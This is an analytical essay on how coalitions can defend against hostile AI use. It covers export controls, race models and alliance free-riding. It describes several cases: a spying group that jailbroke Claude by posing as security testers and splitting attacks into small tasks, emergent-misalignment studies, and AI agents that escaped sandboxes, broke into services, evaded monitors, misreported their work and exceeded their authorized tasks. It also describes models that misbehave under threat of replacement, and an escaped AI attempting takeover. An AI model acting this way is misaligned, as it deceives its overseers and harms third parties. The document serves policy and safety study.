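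### Which controls work against whom

| Control | Rival state | Small group | Weights already copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Useful over years, until the state makes enough of its own | Little effect, because the group needs few chips | Limit how many copies a thief can run |
| Cloud checks and closed accounts | Useful abroad, but not in the state's own data centres | Strong once somebody identifies the group | Useful only when the thief rents computers |
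| Cutting power or networks | Possible only by attacking the state | Strong once somebody finds the machines | Stops those machines but not copies elsewhere |
| Courts and police | Almost none on the state's territory | Strong where countries cooperate | Can remove public copies but not hidden ones |
| Threat of sabotage | Possible, but slow to stop a project and risky | Weak, because the group has no large data centre | None |

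Export controls are the least dangerous of these measures against a rival state and the slowest to work. The coalition would have to apply them years before a conflict and keep smuggling low enough for them to be effective. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend tracking chips after sale and adding software that reports their location. Even perfect tracking would not cover chips that the rival makes itself.

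Small groups are much more vulnerable because they depend on services that the coalition's members run, but the groups are hard to find. A cloud company that spots a group's account can stop the group's attack without using any of the chips the coalition has set aside for defence.

Control of data centres can limit what a thief can do with stolen model weights, though no chokepoint can get the weights back. An attacker shut out of data centres may have to run the stolen model slowly on scattered machines, or use a weaker one that fits on a home computer. That could give the coalition several more months to prepare, unless the thief is a rival state with its own data centres.

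## What unrestricted AI costs those who use it

An attacker with a stolen or altered model and enough chips to run it still has to get useful work out of it. The model may make mistakes, such as reporting a stolen password that doesn't work. Its training may have given it goals the attacker doesn't share. It may also ignore orders it understands, for example by breaking into a company the attacker told it to leave alone.

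All of these problems lower *e_A*, the attacker's retained effectiveness in the bookkeeping inequality, and a small drop could decide the outcome. In the earlier example, the coalition trailed 3.5 to 4 at a *k* of 0.65, so it would lead if the attacker's AI lost more than an eighth of its effectiveness.

### Spies whose AI made things up

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says the group used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. A handful of the attempted break-ins succeeded.

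The operators got past Claude's safeguards by claiming to work for security firms testing defences and by dividing each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude then did 80–90% of the hands-on work, including mapping networks, writing attack code and trying stolen passwords. The operators chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as moving from scouting to attack, using stolen passwords to go deeper into a network, and deciding which data to take.

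These approvals took little time. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work. In another, Claude searched a database for two to six hours, and the review took five to twenty minutes. Even with the longest review and the shortest run, one person could supervise six such runs at once.

But Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, and it presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check every result carefully, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

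This is Anthropic's own account. The company names no victims and gives no technical traces, such as internet addresses, that outsiders could check. It also urges security teams to use more AI, which it sells. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, said he didn't believe attackers could get these models to do things nobody else could. Kevin Beaumont, an independent security researcher, said the attackers weren't inventing anything new. The 80–90% figure may be too high, but the account of false findings is easier to believe because it makes Anthropic's product look worse.

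The errors help a coalition less than they might seem to, because its own AI makes them too. Claude exaggerated the severity of software flaws when it worked for defenders in Project Glasswing. If errors make both sides 30% less effective, the same side still leads.

GTG-1002 also made its AI wait for human approval, as a restricted coalition would. Waiting probably hurt the group less than it would hurt a defender, because the group could choose when to attack, while a defender may have to wait for approval during an attack.

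### Training that spreads bad behaviour

An attacker who wants a better hacking model might train an existing one on examples of harmful work. Such training can also make the model behave maliciously in unrelated tasks, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 when they gave OpenAI's GPT-4o further training on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code.

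Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI with bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They trained each copy of GPT-4o on 6,000 questions with wrong answers from a single subject, then tested it on 44 prompts designed to reveal bad intentions. When asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Wrong answers in every subject produced misalignment, and correct answers did not.

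The researchers think a model learns to imitate many characters, including villains, from its original training text. They think training on wrong answers strengthens the villains, because a villain is more likely to give such answers. They found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern in the original model made it misaligned, and weakening it in the copies trained on wrong answers made them less misaligned.

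An attacker wouldn't avoid the problem by starting with a model that had never learned to refuse. Wang and colleagues tested such a version of GPT-4o, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary one. When they rewarded OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini for giving wrong answers, the version without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the version with it.

Later studies disagree about how common emergent misalignment is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open-weight models, and larger models were more prone to it. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports a significant rate, 18%, in only one of six small models, and attributes this rarity to the ordinary conversations mixed into the training. But in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), all four models, including those whose earlier training had made them unusually well behaved, became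 misaligned after training on each of three harmful datasets.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that models usually became more misaligned as they got better at the narrow task. This is a problem for an attacker who wants a model that is expert at hacking, especially one who starts with the largest open-weight model available.

An attacker who knows about the misalignment can usually prevent it by stopping training early, which keeps more than 90% of task performance, according to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. An attacker that lost 10% of its effectiveness this way would still lead the coalition in the earlier example, by 3.6 to 3.5.

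Retraining also takes little data. Wang and colleagues started with a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. After they retrained it on 120 examples of secure code, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Retraining on correct health advice instead left 0.5% misaligned, but the model remained more willing to write insecure code, so an attacker would presumably choose the health advice.

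It isn't clear how well these experiments represent an attacker's training. The models learned to give bad answers to the people they were supposed to help, whereas an attacker would train a model to serve its user well and harm somebody else. Such training might damage the model's loyalty less. However, Wang and colleagues also trained a model to cheat on real programming problems. It didn't become broadly malicious, but it deceived people more often and sabotaged attempts to oversee it. A criminal group would have trouble using an AI that lied about its results.

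### What a model loses with its safeguards

Attackers can avoid most of this by removing refusals without teaching the model any harmful task. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that emergent misalignment differs from getting past a model's safeguards, because a misaligned model may still refuse a directly harmful request. An attacker who trains a model badly could end up with one that gives malicious advice but won't hack.

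Removing refusals seems to reduce a model's general ability only slightly. When Andrew Arditi and his colleagues tested the method behind "abliteration" in 2024, the altered models scored about as well as the originals on most standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. They did worse on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. A small loss of truthfulness could matter to an attacker who already has to check for false findings, but these tests didn't measure performance on long hacking tasks.

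OpenAI's GPT-4o without safety training gives some idea of the side effects of never teaching a model to refuse. Wang and colleagues gave it a misalignment score of 7% because it behaved badly in a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to vulnerable users who hadn't mentioned it. Such behavior would be unacceptable in a public product but would hardly hinder a criminal who wanted help breaking into a network.

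### What disobedience cost OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI described a new model that could work on one task for a long time. Earlier models had stopped when they reached the limits of their isolated environment, but this one often looked for a way out. In one case, it posted its results publicly on GitHub despite instructions to post them only on Slack. The same persistence would be useful in a hacking tool, so an attacker might not want to train it away.

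In the same month, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models intended for release. On 18 August it was still delaying its largest planned training run. Some other research continued throughout.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. When the system raises its most serious kind of alarm, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the work if they can't.

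In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws, which the company then fixed.

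Two outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, found more weaknesses. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had repaired all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified the repairs.

OpenAI also shelved a product, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September. It had planned to release the model in October. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond its authorized tasks without asking. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems: "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off."

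Its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Customers waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer, depending on when in October OpenAI would have released the earlier model. The delay didn't solve the whole problem. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

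The incidents also brought legal and political trouble. OpenAI had to tell more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that a Senate subcommittee scheduled a hearing on rogue AI agents, and that Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from releasing new models without outside safety checks. But Florida had already sued the company in June, before the break-in.

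Both pauses have ended. Together they lasted 25 days, about 7% of a year, and didn't stop all of OpenAI's research. The monitoring may cost more in the long run, because OpenAI has to pay for it as long as it runs such models. Investors don't seem to consider the costs ruinous, since Bloomberg reports that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion in November.

### Whether an attacker would bear these costs

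A criminal group wouldn't notify its AI's victims or wait for regulators, and it could skip monitoring the AI altogether. At a *k* of 0.65, using a sixth of its chips for monitoring would weaken the group by about 11%. Skipping the monitoring makes sense only if the AI's disobedience would weaken the group by less than that.

Disobedience could easily do the group more harm if it exposed them. If each attack the AI made without orders had a 5% chance of revealing who was behind it, the chance of exposure after twenty such attacks would be 64%. OpenAI could admit what its agents had done and carry on, but a criminal group might lose its servers and its members might go to prison. A spy agency could find that its AI had attacked an ally or started a conflict that its government didn't want.

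An attacker's AI may also turn against the attacker. *AM-Bench* (2026) tested ten leading models in 35 scenarios, many of which threatened the AI or its goals and gave it an opportunity to misbehave. The open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 misbehaved 33.1% of the time on average, and xAI's Grok 4.20 36.3%. OpenAI's models had lower rates. Without a threat and an opportunity, misbehaviour almost disappeared, so attackers could reduce the danger by hiding any plan to replace the AI from it.

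Many attacks can succeed even with an unreliable AI. If "a handful" means that GTG-1002 broke into five of its 30 targets, each attempt had about a one-in-six chance. Suppose the AI's errors and disobedience halved that to one in twelve. For a group that would accept any victim, the chance of at least one success in 30 independent attempts would fall from more than 99% to 93%. For a group that needed to break into one particular ministry, the chance would fall from 17% to 8%.

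Destruction usually takes fewer successful steps than theft or construction. To black out a town, a saboteur's AI has to get into the grid's control system and switch something off, while a spy's AI has to get in, stay hidden, find the right files and copy them. If each step works 80% of the time, the saboteur succeeds 64% of the time and the spy 41%. A saboteur also may not mind if the AI does more damage than it was told to.

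Biological weapons are an important exception, because somebody has to build one before using it. An unreliable AI would therefore handicap a group trying to make a pathogen much more than one trying to damage computers. A false claim about a laboratory procedure could waste weeks and expensive materials, whereas an attacker can check a password in seconds.

### An AI with no master to disobey

An AI acting for itself has no owner to disobey, and nobody will shelve it for exceeding its authority. It still makes mistakes, and no operator checks its findings. When Claude invented a password, GTG-1002's operators lost some time. If an escaped AI with only a few machines acted on a similar false finding, it might expose itself and lose them all.

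An AI attempting a takeover also has to control its own copies. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face without orders from a person, so copies can evidently cooperate. But those agents were working on the same test, and a takeover would require copies to work separately on different tasks for weeks or months. The AI would also eventually have reason to replace old copies with better ones, and similar threats made models misbehave in *AM-Bench*.

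Building a more capable successor is riskier still. Emergent misalignment could change the successor's goals while the AI was training it to hack. Flaws can also spread unnoticed. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned model produce sequences of numbers, then removed any containing numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Training on the remaining sequences could still make a model misaligned. An AI that trained its successor on its own output might pass on its goals this way, but it might also pass on unwanted traits.

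A cautious AI would have to test its successors and monitor its copies, so it would face an alignment tax of its own. If it stopped improving because it decided building a successor was too dangerous, the coalition's AI could keep improving. A reckless AI would avoid the delay but might create a rival.

### Which attacker loses most

A human attacker whose AI is obedient loses the least by using unrestricted AI. The AI still makes mistakes, but the coalition's AI makes similar ones, and the attacker can check important results in minutes. The coalition shouldn't count on this attacker being at a large disadvantage, particularly if they have removed the refusals from a good open-weight model without retraining it.

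An AI acting for itself is in between. Its mistakes are most dangerous early on, when it has few machines, and it may have trouble with its successors later. Between those stages, it avoids the conflicts between user and AI that delayed OpenAI so much.

People whose AI is unreliable lose the most, because they have to deal with errors, wrong goals and disobedience all at once. These losses matter most when the attacker has a precise aim and a lot to lose from exposure, as a spy agency does. But a rival state could also pay to monitor its AI. If it had a seventh of the coalition's compute, its AI would have to lose more than half its effectiveness before the coalition led at a *k* of 0.65. For an attacker with a twentieth of the coalition's compute, a loss of about an eighth would be enough.

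## Whether a coalition keeps its restrictions under pressure

The comparisons so far assume that every member stays in the coalition and keeps its restrictions. If a company that owns a fifth of the coalition's compute leaves, a twentyfold lead over a hostile AI falls to sixteenfold. If the company then drops its safeguards and the AI takes over its chips, the lead falls to about threefold, because the AI gains the compute the coalition lost. Members have reasons to loosen their restrictions, since each bears the burden of its own delays and refusals while everyone shares the safety they provide.

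### Two teams in a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this temptation. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability *c* is a random number between 0 and *μ*, and each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works.

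A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When *μ* is large, skill matters more than cutting corners.

Take two teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own. If one of them lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the team gains *εse*/*μ*. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster, which costs it *ε*/2. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

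$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{\mu}{2e}$$

With *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, both teams choose *s* = 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. If they dislike each other half as much (*e* = 0.5), they choose complete safety. With *n* teams, the 2 in the formula becomes *n*, so five teams with *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1 would choose *s* = 0.2 and face an 80% risk.

The table uses Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to compare what teams know.

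| Race | Risk if teams know nothing | If each knows its own capability | If all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Knowing more about capabilities raises the risk in every row, because a team skimps on safety to compensate if it knows it is weak, or to stay ahead if it knows a rival is close behind. Extra teams usually raise the risk too, except when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability. In that case, a larger field makes it less likely that the winner is a weak team taking chances.

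These results seem to be a reason not to let coalition members share their test results, but they come from a model in which even the smallest lead guarantees victory. Luck also plays a part in the model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023). There, states compete less when they learn they are far apart, but drastically reduce safety when they learn they are close. Overall, public knowledge of everyone's capability is less risky than private knowledge unless small leads are highly decisive. The paper also finds that a race becomes more dangerous when the loser's carelessness, as well as the winner's, can cause a disaster.

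A coalition's members may put more pressure on each other than outsiders do, since the members can be closer in compute. The United States has about seven times China's compute, but OpenAI has only slightly more than Google DeepMind. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of a model of competing developers, reports that safety is lower when competitors are evenly matched. It can be especially low when one has a small lead, because those behind may give up safety to catch up. Safety is higher when one has an overwhelming lead, because the leader can take more precautions and still stay ahead.

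Rivals that are far behind may also be more careful than the coalition fears. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found that a lagging state won't use a risky technology before catching up if it isn't very capable, or if the hostility between the states is moderate. Greater hostility makes states more willing to accept danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

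### Slowing down alone

A careful coalition member might hope that others would follow its example. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much such an example would achieve among three AI companies. Each company decides how much of its compute to devote to making its models more capable. Going faster improves a company's odds of winning a commercial prize, and the company bears only a third of the danger it adds.

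In Gan's main example, racing companies spend half their compute on this research and face a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximizes the companies' joint profits, they would take 69 months instead of 18 to make the same progress, and the risk would fall to 6%. If one company adopted the slower pace alone, the others would cut the share of compute they spend on this research only from 50% to 35%. The risk would then fall to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as under the common rule.

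The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose the strength of competition so that the companies would race at the assumed speed. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight. If the risk from racing were 25% instead, the common rule would still lower it to about 4%, but the gap between racing and coordination would shrink from 69 percentage points to 21.

In this model, the risk also rises with the number of competitors, from 53% with two companies to 81% with four. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a similar result from another model, in which each firm shifts resources from safety to speed as more firms enter. An alliance of many developers has more chips to defend itself with, but also more members trying to outpace each other.

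A country with a lead has more room to slow down alone. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) considers a follower that is six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's discoveries. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy, so it needs 12 months to catch up. A coalition with such a lead could spend just under a year on safety and stay ahead, but only if the follower's own research is slow.

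### When safety becomes cheaper

Less burdensome restrictions should be easier for members to keep, but they may not make AI systems safer. The *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), starts with a scenario in which researchers discover an inexpensive way to align many AI systems and every company learns how to use it. A few years later, the systems in use are just as risky as before.

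Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* attributes this to *risk compensation*, taking more risk when an activity becomes safer. Suppose a company accepts a 5% risk of disaster from its best model, and a breakthrough cuts that risk to 2%. The company can keep the safer model or build a more capable one that brings the risk back to 5%. If a rival chooses the more capable model, the company may feel forced to do the same.

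The safety gain from a breakthrough lasts if companies have already reached a *performance boundary*, where more capability is prohibitively expensive. Companies that never cared about safety are more likely to have reached it, so a breakthrough may improve safety most at those companies. Small improvements can tempt more careful companies to take extra risks. Modeling Cooperation considers it very unlikely that a breakthrough would leave the world in more danger than before.

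In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if companies kept developing at the same pace. They speed up instead, so the risk falls only to 66%. On these numbers, cutting the alignment tax is still worthwhile, but faster development cancels about a quarter of the benefit.

### Leaving the defence to others

A coalition member can keep every restriction and still contribute little to the common defence. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) explains why with two imaginary countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. Big Atlantis would buy more defence alone than Little Atlantis would because it has more to protect. Once they are allies, whatever Big Atlantis buys protects both. If that is more than Little Atlantis would buy alone, Little Atlantis buys nothing.

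The two countries together also buy too little defence. Suppose one more unit costs $10 million and is worth $9 million to Big Atlantis and $4 million to Little Atlantis. The alliance would gain $3 million by buying it, but neither country will pay for it alone.

In 1964, the United States spent 9.0% of its national product on defence and Luxembourg spent 1.7%. Among the 14 NATO countries that Olson and Zeckhauser examined, larger economies tended to spend a larger share, with a rank correlation of 0.49. If contributions to an AI coalition were also uneven, and members with half its chips contributed nothing, a twentyfold lead would effectively be tenfold.

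The pattern has exceptions. Portugal spent 7.7%, more than any other NATO member except the United States, while it was fighting an independence movement in Angola. Forces that serve a country's own purposes can also strengthen the alliance, and *The Economic Theory of Alliances* (Sandler, 1993) surveys later work on such joint benefits. A cloud company that secures its own data centres protects both itself and its allies, so it needs little encouragement. Companies need more encouragement to pay the volunteers who maintain open-source software, because every competitor benefits equally.

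Serious danger can also reduce free-riding. Britain maintained or increased its war effort from 1941 to 1944, even though American mobilization increasingly protected it. Members of a coalition under attack might therefore contribute much more than in peacetime, but filters, backups and software repairs have to be in place before the attack.

### Four rules under pressure

History gives some idea of which restrictions survive when breaking them looks useful. In treaties of 1930 and 1936, the United States agreed that submarines would not sink merchant ships without first putting their crews in a safe place. Within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, the US Navy ordered unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan. The historian Joel Holwitt shows in *"Execute against Japan"* (2009) that naval leaders had been preparing for this before the attack.

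Obeying the rule would have forced American submarines to surface near ships that might carry guns and could radio for help. The submarines ignored it to great effect, sinking more than half of the merchant tonnage that Japan lost. Japan's own submarines concentrated on warships, so American leaders had little reason to fear similar attacks on American merchant ships.

The Soviet Union secretly broke a ban in peacetime. It signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons, which had no inspection system, and then greatly expanded its germ-weapons programme. The programme employed tens of thousands of people at institutes that looked civilian. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which Soviet officials blamed on bad meat. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, described the programme to Britain after he defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin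 admitted its existence in 1992.

In the Toshiba-Kongsberg case, two companies broke the Western coalition's export rules. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan sold the Soviet Union large milling machines for making submarine propellers, and Kongsberg of Norway supplied the controllers. The sellers misdescribed the equipment to get around the rules. Toshiba Machine earned about $17 million from the first four machines, while the United States and its allies faced the risk of quieter Soviet submarines. An employee of a Japanese trading company exposed the sale in 1985. The United States later barred Toshiba Machine's products for three years, but the Soviet Union kept the machines.

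The ban on gas held between the main European armies of the Second World War, even though both sides had large stocks. Scruples can't explain this, because Germany murdered millions of people with gas in its camps. Italy had used gas in Ethiopia, and Japan used it in China, against opponents that couldn't respond in kind. Germany had nerve agents and wrongly believed the Allies did too. In 1944, Churchill asked for a study of using gas, and his military advisers warned against it, partly because Germany would retaliate.

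An army that used gas couldn't hide it and had to expect gas in return. Commanders also doubted that gas would win the war, since soldiers on both sides had masks. The United States used its submarines just as openly, but it had more to gain and less retaliation to fear. The Soviet Union and Toshiba Machine relied on secrecy.

An AI developer that removes a safeguard from a public model is fairly easy to catch, because anyone can test the model. Skipping safety work inside a data centre is much easier to hide. Retaliation is also less useful than it was with gas. A retaliatory gas attack hurts the side that broke the rule, but a developer that drops its own safeguards in response to a careless rival mainly adds to a danger they share.

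### What companies did in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI nevertheless allowed for this response in April 2025. Its Preparedness Framework, which sets the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, says it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions make the clause less dangerous than an automatic adjustment would be, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them.

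Anthropic went further in February 2026, when a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to what the race models predict. A lead can therefore make a company more willing to keep its restrictions, as well as offset the handicap they impose. But a company with several close rivals may never have a large enough lead.

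In the same month, the US defence department demanded that Anthropic allow all lawful uses of its models. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department declared the company a supply-chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department, which it said contained similar limits. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures.

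Governments may enforce a coalition's rules, but this dispute shows that they can also punish a member for keeping a restriction, particularly if another supplier is ready to take over. Anthropic kept its limits despite the threat, so pressure from a powerful customer doesn't always succeed.

OpenAI's pauses and its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra show that a leading company can bear some delay while its rivals carry on. But both pauses were short. OpenAI's own systems had also just caused serious incidents, and precautions are harder to maintain when nobody has seen the danger yet.

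### What governments did

The European Union's AI law shows that even binding rules can be postponed before they apply. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), a change that took effect on 27 July moved the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 and August 2027 to December 2027 and August 2028. These duties cover uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so the delay does little to weaken defences against hacking or pandemics. The same change added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, which apply from 2 December 2026.

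In September, Dario Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate a slower pace, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right".

Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. Trump said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The agreement between Anthropic and OpenAI covers the easiest part of the proposal. Evaluators can make careless work harder to hide, but their presence doesn't oblige a company to slow down.

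On 29 September Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan lists its four layers: internal controls that monitor each model's capabilities and alignment, a team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, contains no penalties and sets no limit on speed, and the companies don't have to publish the audits.

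In Gan's model, the accord therefore leaves each company with as much to gain from racing as before. Audits could still lead companies to do more safety work. If every company raised the share of compute it uses for safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall from 75% to about 54%, even though the companies would race faster. With the same safety work and a common rule on speed, the risk would fall to 4%. The model doesn't measure how well auditors do their jobs.

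Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that on 25 September the American government announced a dialogue with China and a channel for discussing AI incidents. The next exchange was due by November. A channel could help either government explain an accident before the other mistakes it for an attack, but it doesn't commit either of them to any restriction.

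### Checking on each other

A stronger agreement would need inspections, which the biological weapons treaty lacked. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that the United States and China begin by telling each other where their major data centres are and how capable their AI has become. This would prepare for mutual inspections and help each country judge when restraint was necessary. In the race models, however, sharing this information could make matters worse if the two countries learned that they were almost level and that a small lead would decide the race.

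Gan works out how good inspections would have to be. In the example, a country values a mutual pause at 2.5, a mutual race at 1.0 and a successful secret advance at 3.2. If inspectors discover the secret advance in time, the other country restarts its own programme, and both end up in a race. With a probability *p* of timely discovery, cheating doesn't pay if

$$(1 - p) \times 3.2 + p \times 1.0 \le 2.5$$

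This requires *p* to be at least 32%. Inspectors could deter cheating without being near-perfect, because the cheat would risk losing a valuable agreement. But at 32%, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three. Gan made up the values as an illustration. A government that expected a decisive military advantage from cheating would need a stronger deterrent.

Inspections also have to become faster as a pause continues. Both countries keep adding chips, so a secret project needs less time to overtake the paused leader:

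| Time since the pause began | Time the follower needs to catch up |
|---|---|
| 0 months | 12 months |
| 12 months | 8.6 months |
| 24 months | 5.7 months |

In Gan's example, the agreement breaks down after about 19 months, when fast enough inspections begin to cost more than a country gains from the pause. Halving the cost of inspections would make the agreement last almost 32 months, and doubling it would make the agreement impossible from the start. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, less than the 6.9 months the agreement needs, so the agreement would never hold. A coalition with a large lead in compute is therefore in a better position to negotiate a pause than one whose rival has almost caught up. An agreement that also limited new chips would last longer.

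Gan assumes that each country would rather race than pause, whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* disputes this, arguing that supporters of racing overestimate its benefits and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If governments accepted this argument, they would need fewer inspections because they would be less tempted to cheat. But each would have to believe that the other had accepted it too.

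### Rewards for staying and penalties for leaving

Sharing discoveries could remove much of the reason to race. In Gan's model, companies that immediately publish everything they learn about making AI more capable slow down to the pace of the common rule, because none can get ahead and each bears the full danger of its own research. Real companies would publish late and keep some discoveries private, which would bring back part of the race. Foreign rivals could also read whatever they published.

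A coalition could limit this by sharing its best models only with members that keep the rules. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 offered a similar bargain, in which countries without nuclear weapons promised not to build them and received access to civilian nuclear technology. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* suggests discounting compute for developers that pass a safety audit. A plain subsidy can backfire, because helping a careful company may encourage its competitors to take more risks to catch up.

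Conditional access also avoids a weakness that Olson and Zeckhauser found in military alliances. A large ally can't credibly threaten to abandon a small one, because conquering the small ally would strengthen the enemy. It is easier to close a company's account than to leave a country undefended. But a company that loses access can switch to an open-weight model that is four to seven months behind, so the threat of losing access does little to deter members that don't need the newest model from breaking the rules, though it is serious for those that do.

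Access therefore works better alongside penalties. If the coalition discovers 32% of violations and takes back the profits from those, it must also impose a fine of more than twice the profit to make cheating unattractive. For a $17 million sale like Toshiba Machine's, the fine would be about $36 million. Raising the chance of discovery to 80% would cut it to about $4 million, so better inspections can replace much of the punishment. Companies could also reward employees who report violations, since an insider exposed the Toshiba sale and a defector exposed the Soviet programme.

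A fine has to be imposed before the damage is done, though. The coalition can't take back a model after a member publishes its weights, and a bankrupt company can't pay for the damage from a pandemic. Members could agree in advance that cloud companies will suspend a violator's computing as soon as inspectors confirm a breach. That would stop a company that rents its chips, but a member that owns its data centres could refuse to cooperate unless its government enforced the agreement.

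A pause on AI development would be hard to enforce against the American or Chinese government. If either broke the pause, the other could cut off supplies or resume its own development. Cutting off supplies works slowly, and resuming development brings back the danger the pause was meant to prevent.
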